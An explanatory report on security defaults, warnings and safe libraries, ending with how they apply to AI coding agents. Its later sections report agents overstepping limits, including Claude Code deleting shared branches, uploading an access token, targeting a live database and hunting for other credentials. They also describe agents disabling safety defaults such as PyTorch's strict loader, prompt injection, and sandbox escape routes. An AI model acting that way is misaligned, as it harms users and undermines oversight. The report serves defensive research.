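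PHP, a popular language for websites, once tried to solve this kind of problem with a default that escaped all incoming data. Wurster and van Oorschot explain that this failed because PHP escaped the text before anyone knew where it would end up, and a database query needs different escaping from a web page. Many programmers therefore wrote code to remove the escaping, which also removed the protection, and PHP's developers eventually dropped the feature.

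Google's safe types act at the destination instead. A function that adds content to a page accepts only values of a special type, such as `SafeHtml`, and the compiler rejects ordinary text. Programmers can get a `SafeHtml` value from a template that escapes visitors' input, or from another approved function that guarantees the result is safe. The same idea works against SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the meaning of a database query. The database function accepts only query text that programmers wrote in the source code, and it takes visitors' input separately.

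Security experts then need to check the few functions that create these types, and the compiler checks every place that uses them. According to Kern, this approach nearly eliminated both kinds of vulnerability where Google applied it. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes the wider program as practical and cost-effective.

Google was reporting on its own work, without a control group, and it also improved its testing and training over the same years. But the mechanism makes the claim easier to believe than a falling bug count alone would. If the compiler rejects a program that puts raw text on a page, that mistake can't reach users unless someone bypasses the rule.

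### Android's new code in Rust

There is better data from Android. Much of the operating system is written in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Rust prevents most of these errors by default. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and a program that reaches past the end of a list stops instead of continuing with the wrong data. Programmers have to mark code as `unsafe` to bypass the compiler's checks.

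Android's engineers moved new development toward Rust and other memory-safe languages without rewriting the old code. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

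The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not fall just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. Other measures may have contributed, such as better automated testing and stronger protections in the remaining C and C++ code.

A comparison between languages helps separate these causes. By late 2025, Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 per million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers have had longer to search the older code and the two languages may serve different purposes. But even if the Rust code contained 20 times as many of these flaws as engineers had found, it would have four per million lines, 1/250 of the C and C++ rate.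 Differences in age and purpose are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Costs and remaining risks

Changing a default can break programs, as SnakeYAML's maintainer feared, and rewriting an operating system would take many years. Android's approach avoided most of these problems because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, since people find and fix its flaws over time. So a team can gain a lot by making only its new code safe.

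Rust code may also take less work to maintain. Vander Stoep reported that Android's engineers undid changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in code review. Engineers chose which projects to write in Rust, so differences between projects may explain some of the gap. The figures also leave out the time it takes to learn Rust and connect it to old code.

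Every practical system also needs exceptions to its rules. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and the one potential vulnerability was in such a block, in a library that reads images. Android's engineers fixed it before release, and a separate protection in the memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it. Google's safe types have a similar exception, a function that marks text as safe without checking it. Programmers have to name these exceptions in the code, so reviewers can search for them and focus on that code, which is much less work than checking every line that handles memory or text.

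Rules specific to one application, such as who may open a salary record, remain outside the reach of both Rust and `SafeHtml`.

Google and Android can also require their own engineers to use the safe version, which most library authors cannot do. Wurster and van Oorschot conceded that nobody can stop programmers elsewhere from choosing an insecure library, and likened trying to do so to trying to block illegal copies of music and films. They concluded that the secure library has to be the easiest one to use, which bcrypt was not for the two students who gave up on it.

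## Warnings and default settings: evidence from ordinary users

Software companies have also tried warnings and new default settings on ordinary computer users, a much larger group than programmers, and some have published the results.

For a warning to work, a person has to notice it, understand it, believe that it applies, and act on it, which usually means giving up what they were doing. Researchers have studied these steps most closely with SSL warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm that a website is genuine or when the encryption is too weak. Someone on the same network may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may just have let a certificate expire.

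People often don't notice what a warning says. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an early experiment in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked past an SSL warning without reading it. Only one person could later tell the researchers what it said.

People who read a warning may still misunderstand it. Participants in various studies thought that SSL warnings were about viruses, cookies or software updates. One participant saw no danger because they used a Mac, which might help against a virus but does not stop someone from reading data sent over the connection.

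People are less likely to believe warnings when false alarms are common. One study found that about 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning because they were set up incorrectly. Warnings are more likely to be real on well-run sites, which rarely have faulty certificates. Yet some people reasoned that they could ignore a warning on a bank's website because banks have good security.

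Even someone who believes the warning may still want to see the page.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in use

In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues had 100 people look up information on websites that triggered SSL warnings. On their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, whose warning was harder to get past. The rates were slightly higher on a library's website. Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, concluded that "computer security warnings are not an effective way of addressing computer security", according to iTnews' *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective*.

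Later evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by recording what people did during ordinary browsing. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013:

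| Warning | Clicked through, Firefox | Clicked through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of these six warnings. The malware and phishing results are especially good evidence that warnings can work, because nearly all of those warnings were correct. The SSL results are harder to judge because Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell real attacks from faulty certificates, and a person who clicks past a false alarm isn't harmed.

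The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings came partly from how click-throughs were counted. Firefox saved a person's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at each visit. If someone turned back from one site and visited another nine times, the click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users click through 20% of its SSL warnings, mainly on important sites such as PayPal, and the table excludes those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimate that leaving those out could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

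### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also changed the design so that a bright blue button led back to safety and the link to continue appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

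To separate the effect of a warning's text from that of its design, researchers randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to see one of four warnings. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people turned back.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

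The clearer text made almost no difference by itself, while the new design added about 26 points. Google released the gray version to everyone, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the gain.

The new text did little to improve comprehension. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked which of two things might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email: malware on the computer, or a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% but no better than guessing. When asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, 18% of respondents answered correctly, whichever text they saw.

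The redesign therefore worked much as a safe default does, by making the safe choice the easiest one. It's less clear how much the extra click contributed. Felt and colleagues cite gains of 2% to 15% from adding such steps, but Akhawe and Felt had found that 84% of people who made the first two clicks past Firefox's SSL warning also made the third.

Better comprehension may still be possible. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* reports that a later Firefox redesign met its goals, which included helping people understand the situation. But Google got many more people to turn back without solving the comprehension problem.

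### What repetition does

A good warning can lose its effect when people see it often, which psychologists call habituation.

In a three-week field experiment, researchers built an app store and had students install and rank three unfamiliar Android apps on their own phones each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked to do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

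The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same rejected only 55%. A second group, whose warning kept changing in appearance, still rejected 76%.

Poor comprehension can't explain the decline, because the students knew which permissions to refuse. No app did any harm in either group, so some students may have decided that the warnings were false alarms, but the decline was much smaller in the group with the changing warning.

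Akhawe and Felt saw a similar pattern in Chrome. People clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, with a median time of 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57.4% of the time, with a median of 2.7 seconds. The two errors differ in more than frequency, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This happened less when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different action. Coding agents can show far more than five permission prompts a day.

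### AutoRun and the prompt that attackers could write

AutoRun was a Windows feature that could start a program when someone inserted a disc or connected a USB drive. Windows Vista first showed a window where the person could choose what to do, including refusing to run the program.

The Conficker worm got around this by supplying part of the window's text. The SANS Internet Storm Center showed how a file on an infected drive labeled the option that ran the worm "Open folder to view files" and gave it Windows' own folder icon. The real option to open the folder appeared further down, so a person could read the prompt, believe it and still install the worm.

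People could switch AutoRun off, but Microsoft's instructions for doing so were "not fully effective", according to US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*. Windows 7 removed the option to run a program from the window for USB drives. In November 2009, Microsoft offered the same change for older versions of Windows, but people had to find and download the update. In February 2011, Microsoft added that update to Windows Update, as Shostack (2011), a Microsoft program manager, explains in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*. It was optional at first, but Microsoft soon made it install automatically.

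Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer by malware that used AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and by 74% on Vista, compared with 2010. The Register (2011) reported 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before it.

Microsoft was measuring its own product without a control group. Microsoft had also improved its removal tool over the years, and the malware had other ways to spread. Shostack acknowledged that nobody knew how many infections AutoRun had caused. But the timing is informative, because the update had been available for more than a year, and the large drop Microsoft reported came after it started reaching people who hadn't gone looking for it.

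After the change, AutoRun still worked for CDs and DVDs, and Microsoft provided a tool to restore the old behavior. Shostack said Microsoft had not seen attackers move to discs, which people used less often than USB drives. In Microsoft's data for the first half of 2011, about 43% of malware still spread through AutoRun, according to gHacks' *Windows XP Has 10-Times The Infection Rate Of Windows 7*.

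### Office macros and the attackers who moved on

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals emailed documents with harmful macros for years. For much of that time, Office showed a warning bar with a button that enabled the macros, so attackers only had to persuade people to click it.

In 2022, Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet. The new warning bar had no button to enable them, only one labeled "Learn More". That button opened a page that described the risk and explained how to run the macros anyway (NCSC Ireland, 2022). People had to save the file and remove its Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads. Few people are likely to open the page and follow these steps by accident. In Akhawe and Felt's data, people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

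The security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of macros in the campaigns it tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using VBA macros, the most familiar kind, fell from just under 70 in the first month to just over 21 in the last, according to Computer Weekly.

Over the same period, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by 175%, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. A container file, such as a disk image, holds other files. Attackers used them because the macro block depended on the Mark of the Web, and files inside a container might not carry that mark. Shortcut use alone rose by 1,675%, though from a low base.

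Attackers seem to have adapted in anticipation of the block. Microsoft had announced it in stages from October 2021 and was still rolling it out when Proofpoint's measurements ended. It suspended the rollout in July 2022 after customers complained, then resumed it later that month.

In early 2023, several criminal groups changed methods again and sent harmful files inside OneNote notebooks. IBM saw very little of this after March and thought this was probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous embedded files in April. The decline may have started slightly before the block, as it did with macros.

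Proofpoint counted campaigns, so its figures can't show whether fewer people's computers were infected. Microsoft's AutoRun figures are closer to a measure of harm because they count infections, but they cover only malware that used AutoRun. Neither set of figures measures the change in total harm. The macro block closed a popular route of attack and forced attackers to put effort into others, some of which Microsoft then had to close too.

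### A database default that administrators changed

MongoDB, a popular database program, shows how a safer default can fail. Early versions accepted connections from any network without a password, although the documentation included instructions for administrators to restrict access. Later versions accepted connections only from the same computer unless an administrator changed the setting.

In December 2015, John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted at least 35,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone. That was about 5,000 more than in July. Many ran version 3.0, which had the safer default. Matherly suggested that administrators had changed the setting or had kept their old configuration files when they upgraded.

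Both explanations are plausible. A database that accepts connections only from its own computer can't serve a website on another machine, so many administrators had to change the setting, and the easiest change opened the database to everyone. And an old configuration file counts as a deliberate choice even if nobody has thought about it for years.

### How strong are defaults in general?

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults in many other settings, such as organ donation and retirement saving. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, an effect of that size could mean, for example, that about 65% of people end up with an option when it is the default and about 35% when it is not. The effect varied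 widely between studies, and in some the default made no difference or made people less likely to choose the option.

Those averages may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, a broader group of methods that steer people's choices without forbidding any, including defaults, reminders and clearer information. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with signs of publication bias. The same year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a stronger correction for that bias and got 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

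Despite that result, some nudges may be effective even if the average one is not, because Maier and colleagues found large differences between studies. Defaults are among the more likely to work. Still, the result makes 0.68 an unreliable estimate of the effect of a new security default. Company data have a similar bias, since Microsoft had less reason to write about a default that changed nothing.

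### Inertia and removal

People use the word "default" for two different mechanisms, inertia and removal. With inertia, people keep a setting they could easily change. They may not want to spend the effort, may take the setting as a recommendation, or may never learn they have a choice. Removal takes an option away at the moment someone would use it, so it also stops people who want that option.

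Firefox's SSL warning had a pre-ticked box for remembering an exception permanently, and people left it ticked 78.7% of the time. Inertia explains only part of that figure, because some people would have ticked the box themselves. For some sites, Chrome removed the option to click through its warning, although users could still open the page in another browser.

The AutoRun update relied on both inertia and the removal of an option. It stayed on computers through inertia, because most people accept what Windows Update installs and few look for a tool to reverse it. The update also removed the option to run a program from a USB drive from the window, so Conficker had nothing to relabel. The macro block falls between the two, because a person can still run the macro, but only after several steps. MongoDB's default relied on inertia alone, and administrators changed it when they needed the database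 to do something it prevented.

The difference matters when a coding agent takes the person's place. Much of the reason people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort and attention. An agent can find a setting in the documentation and change it in seconds, and it doesn't get bored. It may therefore switch off a default that blocks its task more readily than a person would, but it may well keep one that doesn't get in the way, as four of the six models did when they used SnakeYAML's plain, unsafe call in the importer task. A fair test would include tasks that the default obstructs, because an agent's behavior on other tasks could make the default look much stronger than it is.

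Removing an option should work on an agent as well as on a person, as long as the agent can't restore the option itself. Displacement is the greater worry. Attackers who could no longer use macros turned to disk images, and an agent that loses one way to finish its task may look for another that nobody thought to block.

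## Safe-by-default libraries when an agent writes the code

A library that rejects dangerous input does so no matter who wrote the code that calls it. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies and concluded that most proposed defenses for coding agents instead rely on the model's judgment.

But an agent can still write code that avoids the protected call, install a version of the library without the protection, or switch the protection off. How often it does so depends partly on why it writes insecure code. Human programmers write insecure code because they have limited attention, avoid extra effort, don't know about a danger or copy bad examples, and models share some of these weaknesses.

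### What a model has in common with a human programmer

Models seem to have something like limited attention, since one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of working, secure code. Ignorance is a weaker parallel with human developers, because *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents often write defects they can identify. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" to its own code and left the code unchanged. The students in Bonn who had never heard of salting couldn't have written such a comment. However, models do lack information about anything that happened after their training data ends, including new library releases.

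Effort is the weakest parallel, because reading and typing cost an agent so little.

*GoodVibe* (2026) assumes, without testing it, that models write insecure code because of habits they pick up from public code during training. The library versions that models name are better evidence of copying. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to note the version of each library they used. For `requests`, a popular Python library with more than 50 releases, 75% of the notes named version 2.31.0. The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before that model's training data ended, probably because older releases appear in more documentation and code.

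A library's maintainers can fix a dangerous call by adding a safe alternative under a new name or by making the existing call safe. A person might learn about the alternative from a changelog, but a model tends to write whatever was common in its training data. SnakeYAML had offered `SafeConstructor` for over ten years, and four of six models still wrote the plain call. If the maintainers make the common call safe, a model that writes it will produce safe code, unless it also specifies a version of the library from before the change.

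### Fourteen frameworks and three prompts

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), the web server benchmark that Kadam used to test review, allows a rough comparison of the effects of a reminder and of the tools a model works with. The researchers wrote specifications for 28 server programs, such as a calculator, a forum and a store for secrets. They asked 11 models to build each program in 14 web frameworks across six languages, which makes 392 tasks. They ran functional tests to check whether each program worked, and then attacked it.

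The models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current agents and wrote each program without running it. On 35% of the tasks, the best model wrote a program that worked and withstood the attacks.

The researchers used three prompts. One didn't mention security, and another asked the model to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third, which they call the oracle prompt, also named and described every weakness the program might have. The general reminder clearly helped only the reasoning models, which is the split that Andročec noted. The oracle prompt gave each model its highest rate, though it usually reduced the number of programs that worked. Vero and colleagues consider it unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every vulnerability.

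Their appendix also breaks the results down by framework. The table below shows the share of working programs vulnerable to code injection, in which an attacker gets the server to run code the attacker chooses. The shares count only programs that could have had this weakness and combine all the models tested with each prompt.

| Framework | Language | No reminder | General reminder | Oracle prompt |
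|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber, Gin and net/http | Go | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actix | Rust | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lumen | PHP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flask | Python | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| aiohttp | Python | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| FastAPI | Python | 42% | 33% | 16% |
| Django | Python | 48% | 28% | 14% |
| Nest | JavaScript | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| Express | JavaScript | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Koa | JavaScript | 44% | 26% | 7% |
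| Fastify | JavaScript | 52% | 23% | 1% |
| Rails | Ruby | 67% | 25% | 33% |

The calculator accounts for most of these flaws. It receives text such as "1 + 2*3" and has to return the answer. Python and JavaScript have a built-in function, `eval`, that runs any text as program code, so a single call solves the task but also runs any other code a visitor sends. Go and Rust have no such function, so a program in either language has to work out the arithmetic another way.

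Across the four JavaScript frameworks, the general reminder lowered the average rate from 42% to 23%, and the oracle prompt, an exact warning from someone who already knew the danger, lowered it to about 4%. The three Go frameworks had a rate of 0% without any reminder. For this one weakness, not having the shortcut was associated with a bigger difference than the general reminder made, and about the same difference as the oracle prompt made.

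### Why the framework may not deserve the credit

The four Python frameworks give a program the same access to `eval`, which is part of the language, yet their rates ranged from 9% to 48%, a gap almost as large as the one between Go and Express. PHP also has an `eval` function, but Lumen's rate was 0%. Something other than access to `eval` must explain much of the variation, so it would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of frameworks by safety. The zeros for Go and Rust are more convincing than the rest of the table because they have a clear explanation and appear with every prompt.

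One likely cause of the variation is that the table counts only programs that passed the functional tests, and different programs passed in different frameworks. This can make the rates misleading. For example, without a reminder, practically every working version of the secret store protected credentials poorly, yet the rate of this weakness across all programs that handle credentials was 0% for Rails and Lumen. Hardly any of their secret stores can have worked, so the program most prone to the weakness barely counted toward their rates.

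The model's familiarity with a language or framework also matters. Vero and colleagues found that o1 did worse with less popular languages and more complex frameworks, and that its working programs in them were also more often vulnerable. Programs using Actix, a Rust framework, had no code injection, but 79% of the eligible ones let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder, compared with 15% to 41% in the other frameworks. A team that moved to Rust to avoid `eval` could end up with more vulnerabilities of another kind.

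Django's results for cross-site scripting show a different limit. Django's templates escape visitors' text by default, which should prevent this attack, but without a reminder, 96% of the working Django programs that could have had the flaw did. The models probably built their pages by joining pieces of text in ordinary code, which bypasses the templates. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its list of files to create included no template. So a model can bypass a safe default without switching it off. Google's safe types make this much harder to do.

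### Chrome extensions and the limits of a framework's rules

A browser extension works under much stricter rules than a web server. Chrome separates an extension's content scripts, which can read and change a web page, from its background scripts, which can use sensitive features such as cookies and browsing history. The two can communicate only by sending messages, and a web page can contact the background script only if the extension's settings file allows it.

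In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to build 140 extensions under these rules and to make sure that each one "works correctly and securely". Vulnerability rates still ranged from 18% to 50% depending on the model, and reached 83% for extensions that handle logins. The most common flaw exposed sensitive browser data, such as cookies, to untrusted code.

Chrome requires the parts of an extension to communicate through messages, but the extension's author has to decide which messages to trust. A background script can send cookies to any sender that requests them without breaking the framework's rules. As with salary records in a payroll system, the framework's designers can't know who should have access to the data.

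These rates don't describe ordinary extensions. Liu and colleagues based their requests on extensions that earlier research had found vulnerable, and they kept the permissions from the original settings files. They used an analyzer to look for dangerous data flows but didn't test whether the extensions worked or whether anyone could exploit the flaws. Their study shows that strict rules can leave plenty of vulnerabilities. Chrome's separation may still have prevented many other attacks, but the study had no comparison without it to show how many.

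### How PyTorch changed `torch.load`

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, changed in much the same way as SnakeYAML. Its `torch.load` function reads a saved model from a file. These files traditionally use pickle, a Python format that can make the computer run almost any function during loading. Loading a model downloaded from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's code.

In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 introduced a safe setting, `weights_only=True`, which makes the loader accept only a short list of functions. It was off by default, and few programmers turned it on because they worried about compatibility, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). Version 2.4 began warning that the default would change. In January 2025, PyTorch (2025) announced version 2.6, which made the safe setting the default and could break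 existing programs.

The change works well for code written by a model. Models tend to write the short call `torch.load("model.pt")`, which appears in years of old code, and under PyTorch 2.6 that line uses the strict loader.

An agent that followed an instruction to set `weights_only=True`, the safe setting for `torch.load`, would still have written a vulnerable program if it used PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an attacker could run code through `torch.load` in those versions even with that setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed this.

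The new default also blocks harmless files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular model collections on the website Hugging Face that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the strict loader refuses. Those collections had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The maintainers of flair, a library for analyzing text, turned the protection off inside its loading function so that their models would keep working. An agent that calls this function gets the unsafe behavior without choosing it or seeing the setting.

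An agent that calls `torch.load` directly can easily find the opt-out. In *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the change, mikaylagawarecki told programmers to set `weights_only=False` for files that contain a complete model object, and described a narrower method that allows particular classes. An instruction file written for agents, skills.sh's *pytorch knowledge patch*, also lists the opt-out as a fix for the loading error, after a safer one, and labels it as unsafe. Agents may therefore read about the opt-out, but these sources don't show how often they use it. The flair case doesn't show that either, because people made that decision.

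The opt-out is especially risky because a malicious file that relies on a forbidden function, such as one that runs system commands, triggers the same kind of refusal as a harmless flair model. An agent that sets `weights_only=False` after every refusal would turn off the protection for the files it is meant to block. The narrower method is safer because the agent has to allow a particular function by name, and a request to allow `os.system` should look suspicious.

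### Old versions can undo a new default

A new default protects only programs that use a library version that includes it. The most direct evidence on which versions current agents choose comes from Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*. They gave 60 tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran each task three times. The tasks asked for features without mentioning libraries. The table shows how many times the agent declared something other than the latest release, out of the runs in which it used the expected library.

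| Where the library comes from | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In the first four rows, the usual way to add a library is to run a command that looks up the latest release and records it. The agents mostly used these commands. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a software project, has no such command, and both agents wrote its version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. For Java libraries, Opus 5.5 looked up releases in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, which fits the difference in their results.

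This is close to a test of defaults on current agents. The same agents chose current versions when the ordinary command supplied them and old ones when they had to supply a version number from memory. But the rows also differ in language, kind of component and how much information the model has about it, so the commands may not explain the whole gap. An old release isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some old choices were sensible, as when a project needed an early version of Java and the agents picked a compiler that still supported it.

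The Java row is relevant to SnakeYAML, which Java projects usually get through Maven. If an agent fills in a version number from memory and it is below 2.0, the project gets the unsafe default again.

Asking models to avoid vulnerable versions did little in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their models answered from memory and couldn't look anything up. The researchers compared their standard prompt with one that told the model to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and with one that supplied a safe version number for each library where one existed. These are four of the ten models:

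| Model | Standard prompt | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given version numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The percentages are the share of answers with at least one library version that has a known vulnerability. They somewhat overstate the danger, because a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library. Still, the general instruction lowered the share by no more than 2.2 percentage points for any model, while the version numbers cut it by about half or more for most models. The version numbers were also text in a prompt, so written instructions can work, but these worked because software had looked up the facts first.

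OpenSSF's guide recommends telling agents to prefer the latest stable release. Sharma and colleagues call this advice weak but didn't test it. It might work better for an agent that can look up releases than a similar instruction did for models that couldn't.

A project's existing files can also lead an agent to install a vulnerable version of a library. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), every agent installed the known-vulnerable version that a project's files specified, in every run. Data from real projects suggest the problem is smaller overall. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of their changes to libraries, compared with 1.6% for people. A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Agents and people may have worked on different projects, so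 the gap is hard to interpret.

Sharma and colleagues' remedy is a program that checks each version as the agent writes it, blocks old ones and names the latest. In runs where the agent first wrote an old version, Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. In both of its failed runs, DeepSeek didn't trust the program's advice. Because the suggested releases were newer than its training data, DeepSeek sometimes suspected an attack, and in one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus 5.5 expressed no such doubts, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat these messages as coming from the user.

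### How much risk a default leaves

A simple formula shows what these results mean for a safer default:

remaining risk = (share of flaws covered × opt-out rate) + share of flaws not covered

The result is a share of the flaws that would have occurred without the default. The opt-out rate is the share of covered cases in which someone turns the default off. All the numbers below are invented:

| Case | Flaws covered | Opt-out rate | Remaining risk |
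|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| Half as many opt-outs | 60% | 5% | 43% |
| Wider coverage | 80% | 10% | 28% |
| Frequent opt-outs | 60% | 50% | 70% |

At the starting point, 6% of the original flaws remain because of opt-outs and 40% because the default never covered them. Covering more flaws therefore helps much more than halving the opt-out rate. For example, removing `eval` can eliminate one route to code injection, but it doesn't prevent cross-site scripting, which affected about 70% of the eligible Go programs in BaxBench when the prompt didn't mention security.

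The calculation needs an extra step when some programs use old versions. If only 70% of the programs in the first row use a version with the new default, the default prevents 70% of 54%, or about 38%, of the original risk, and about 62% remains.

The opt-out rate also has to come from the dangerous cases, not from all uses of the library. Suppose an agent loads 1,000 model files with the strict version of `torch.load`, which refuses 150 harmless files and one malicious file. If the agent turns the protection off after every refusal, it does so for about 15% of the files. Using 15% in the formula would suggest that the default stops most of the attacks it covers, even though it didn't stop the only attack in this example.

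The formula leaves out any new flaws that agents introduce while working around a default. An agent without `eval` might write its own arithmetic parser and make a mistake that lets a long expression crash the server.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned current agents to two versions of a library that differ only in a security default. SnakeYAML would be a good candidate. Researchers could give agents the same upload task with either the old or the new default, and add tasks in which the program has to create Java objects from trusted files, which the new default blocks. The experiment would show how often agents opt out when the default blocks their work, and whether they limit the opt-out to the trusted files.

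## Limits on an agent's actions, and which written rules they can replace

A safe-by-default library affects only the code an agent writes, not the actions it takes while working.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of Claude Code. The agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent tried to help but went further than the user would approve. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. In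 another, an agent that couldn't log in began searching settings files for other credentials.

Agents can also take harmful actions because they misjudge what an action will affect, or because an attacker has hidden instructions in a file or web page (prompt injection). A limit that blocks the action works in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on why the agent tried it.

### Rules, sandboxes and prompts

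Claude Code checks each tool call against deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. If a team denies `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

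According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces these rules, not the model. A deny rule therefore still applies late in a long task, even if the model no longer follows the guidance file. A list of forbidden commands is never complete, though, because an agent can usually start a program in more ways than the list's author thought of.

A sandbox avoids that problem by limiting what any command can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, and every program a command starts inherits them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. If only files are restricted, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any private keys it can read. If only the network is restricted, the agent could change files outside the project, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

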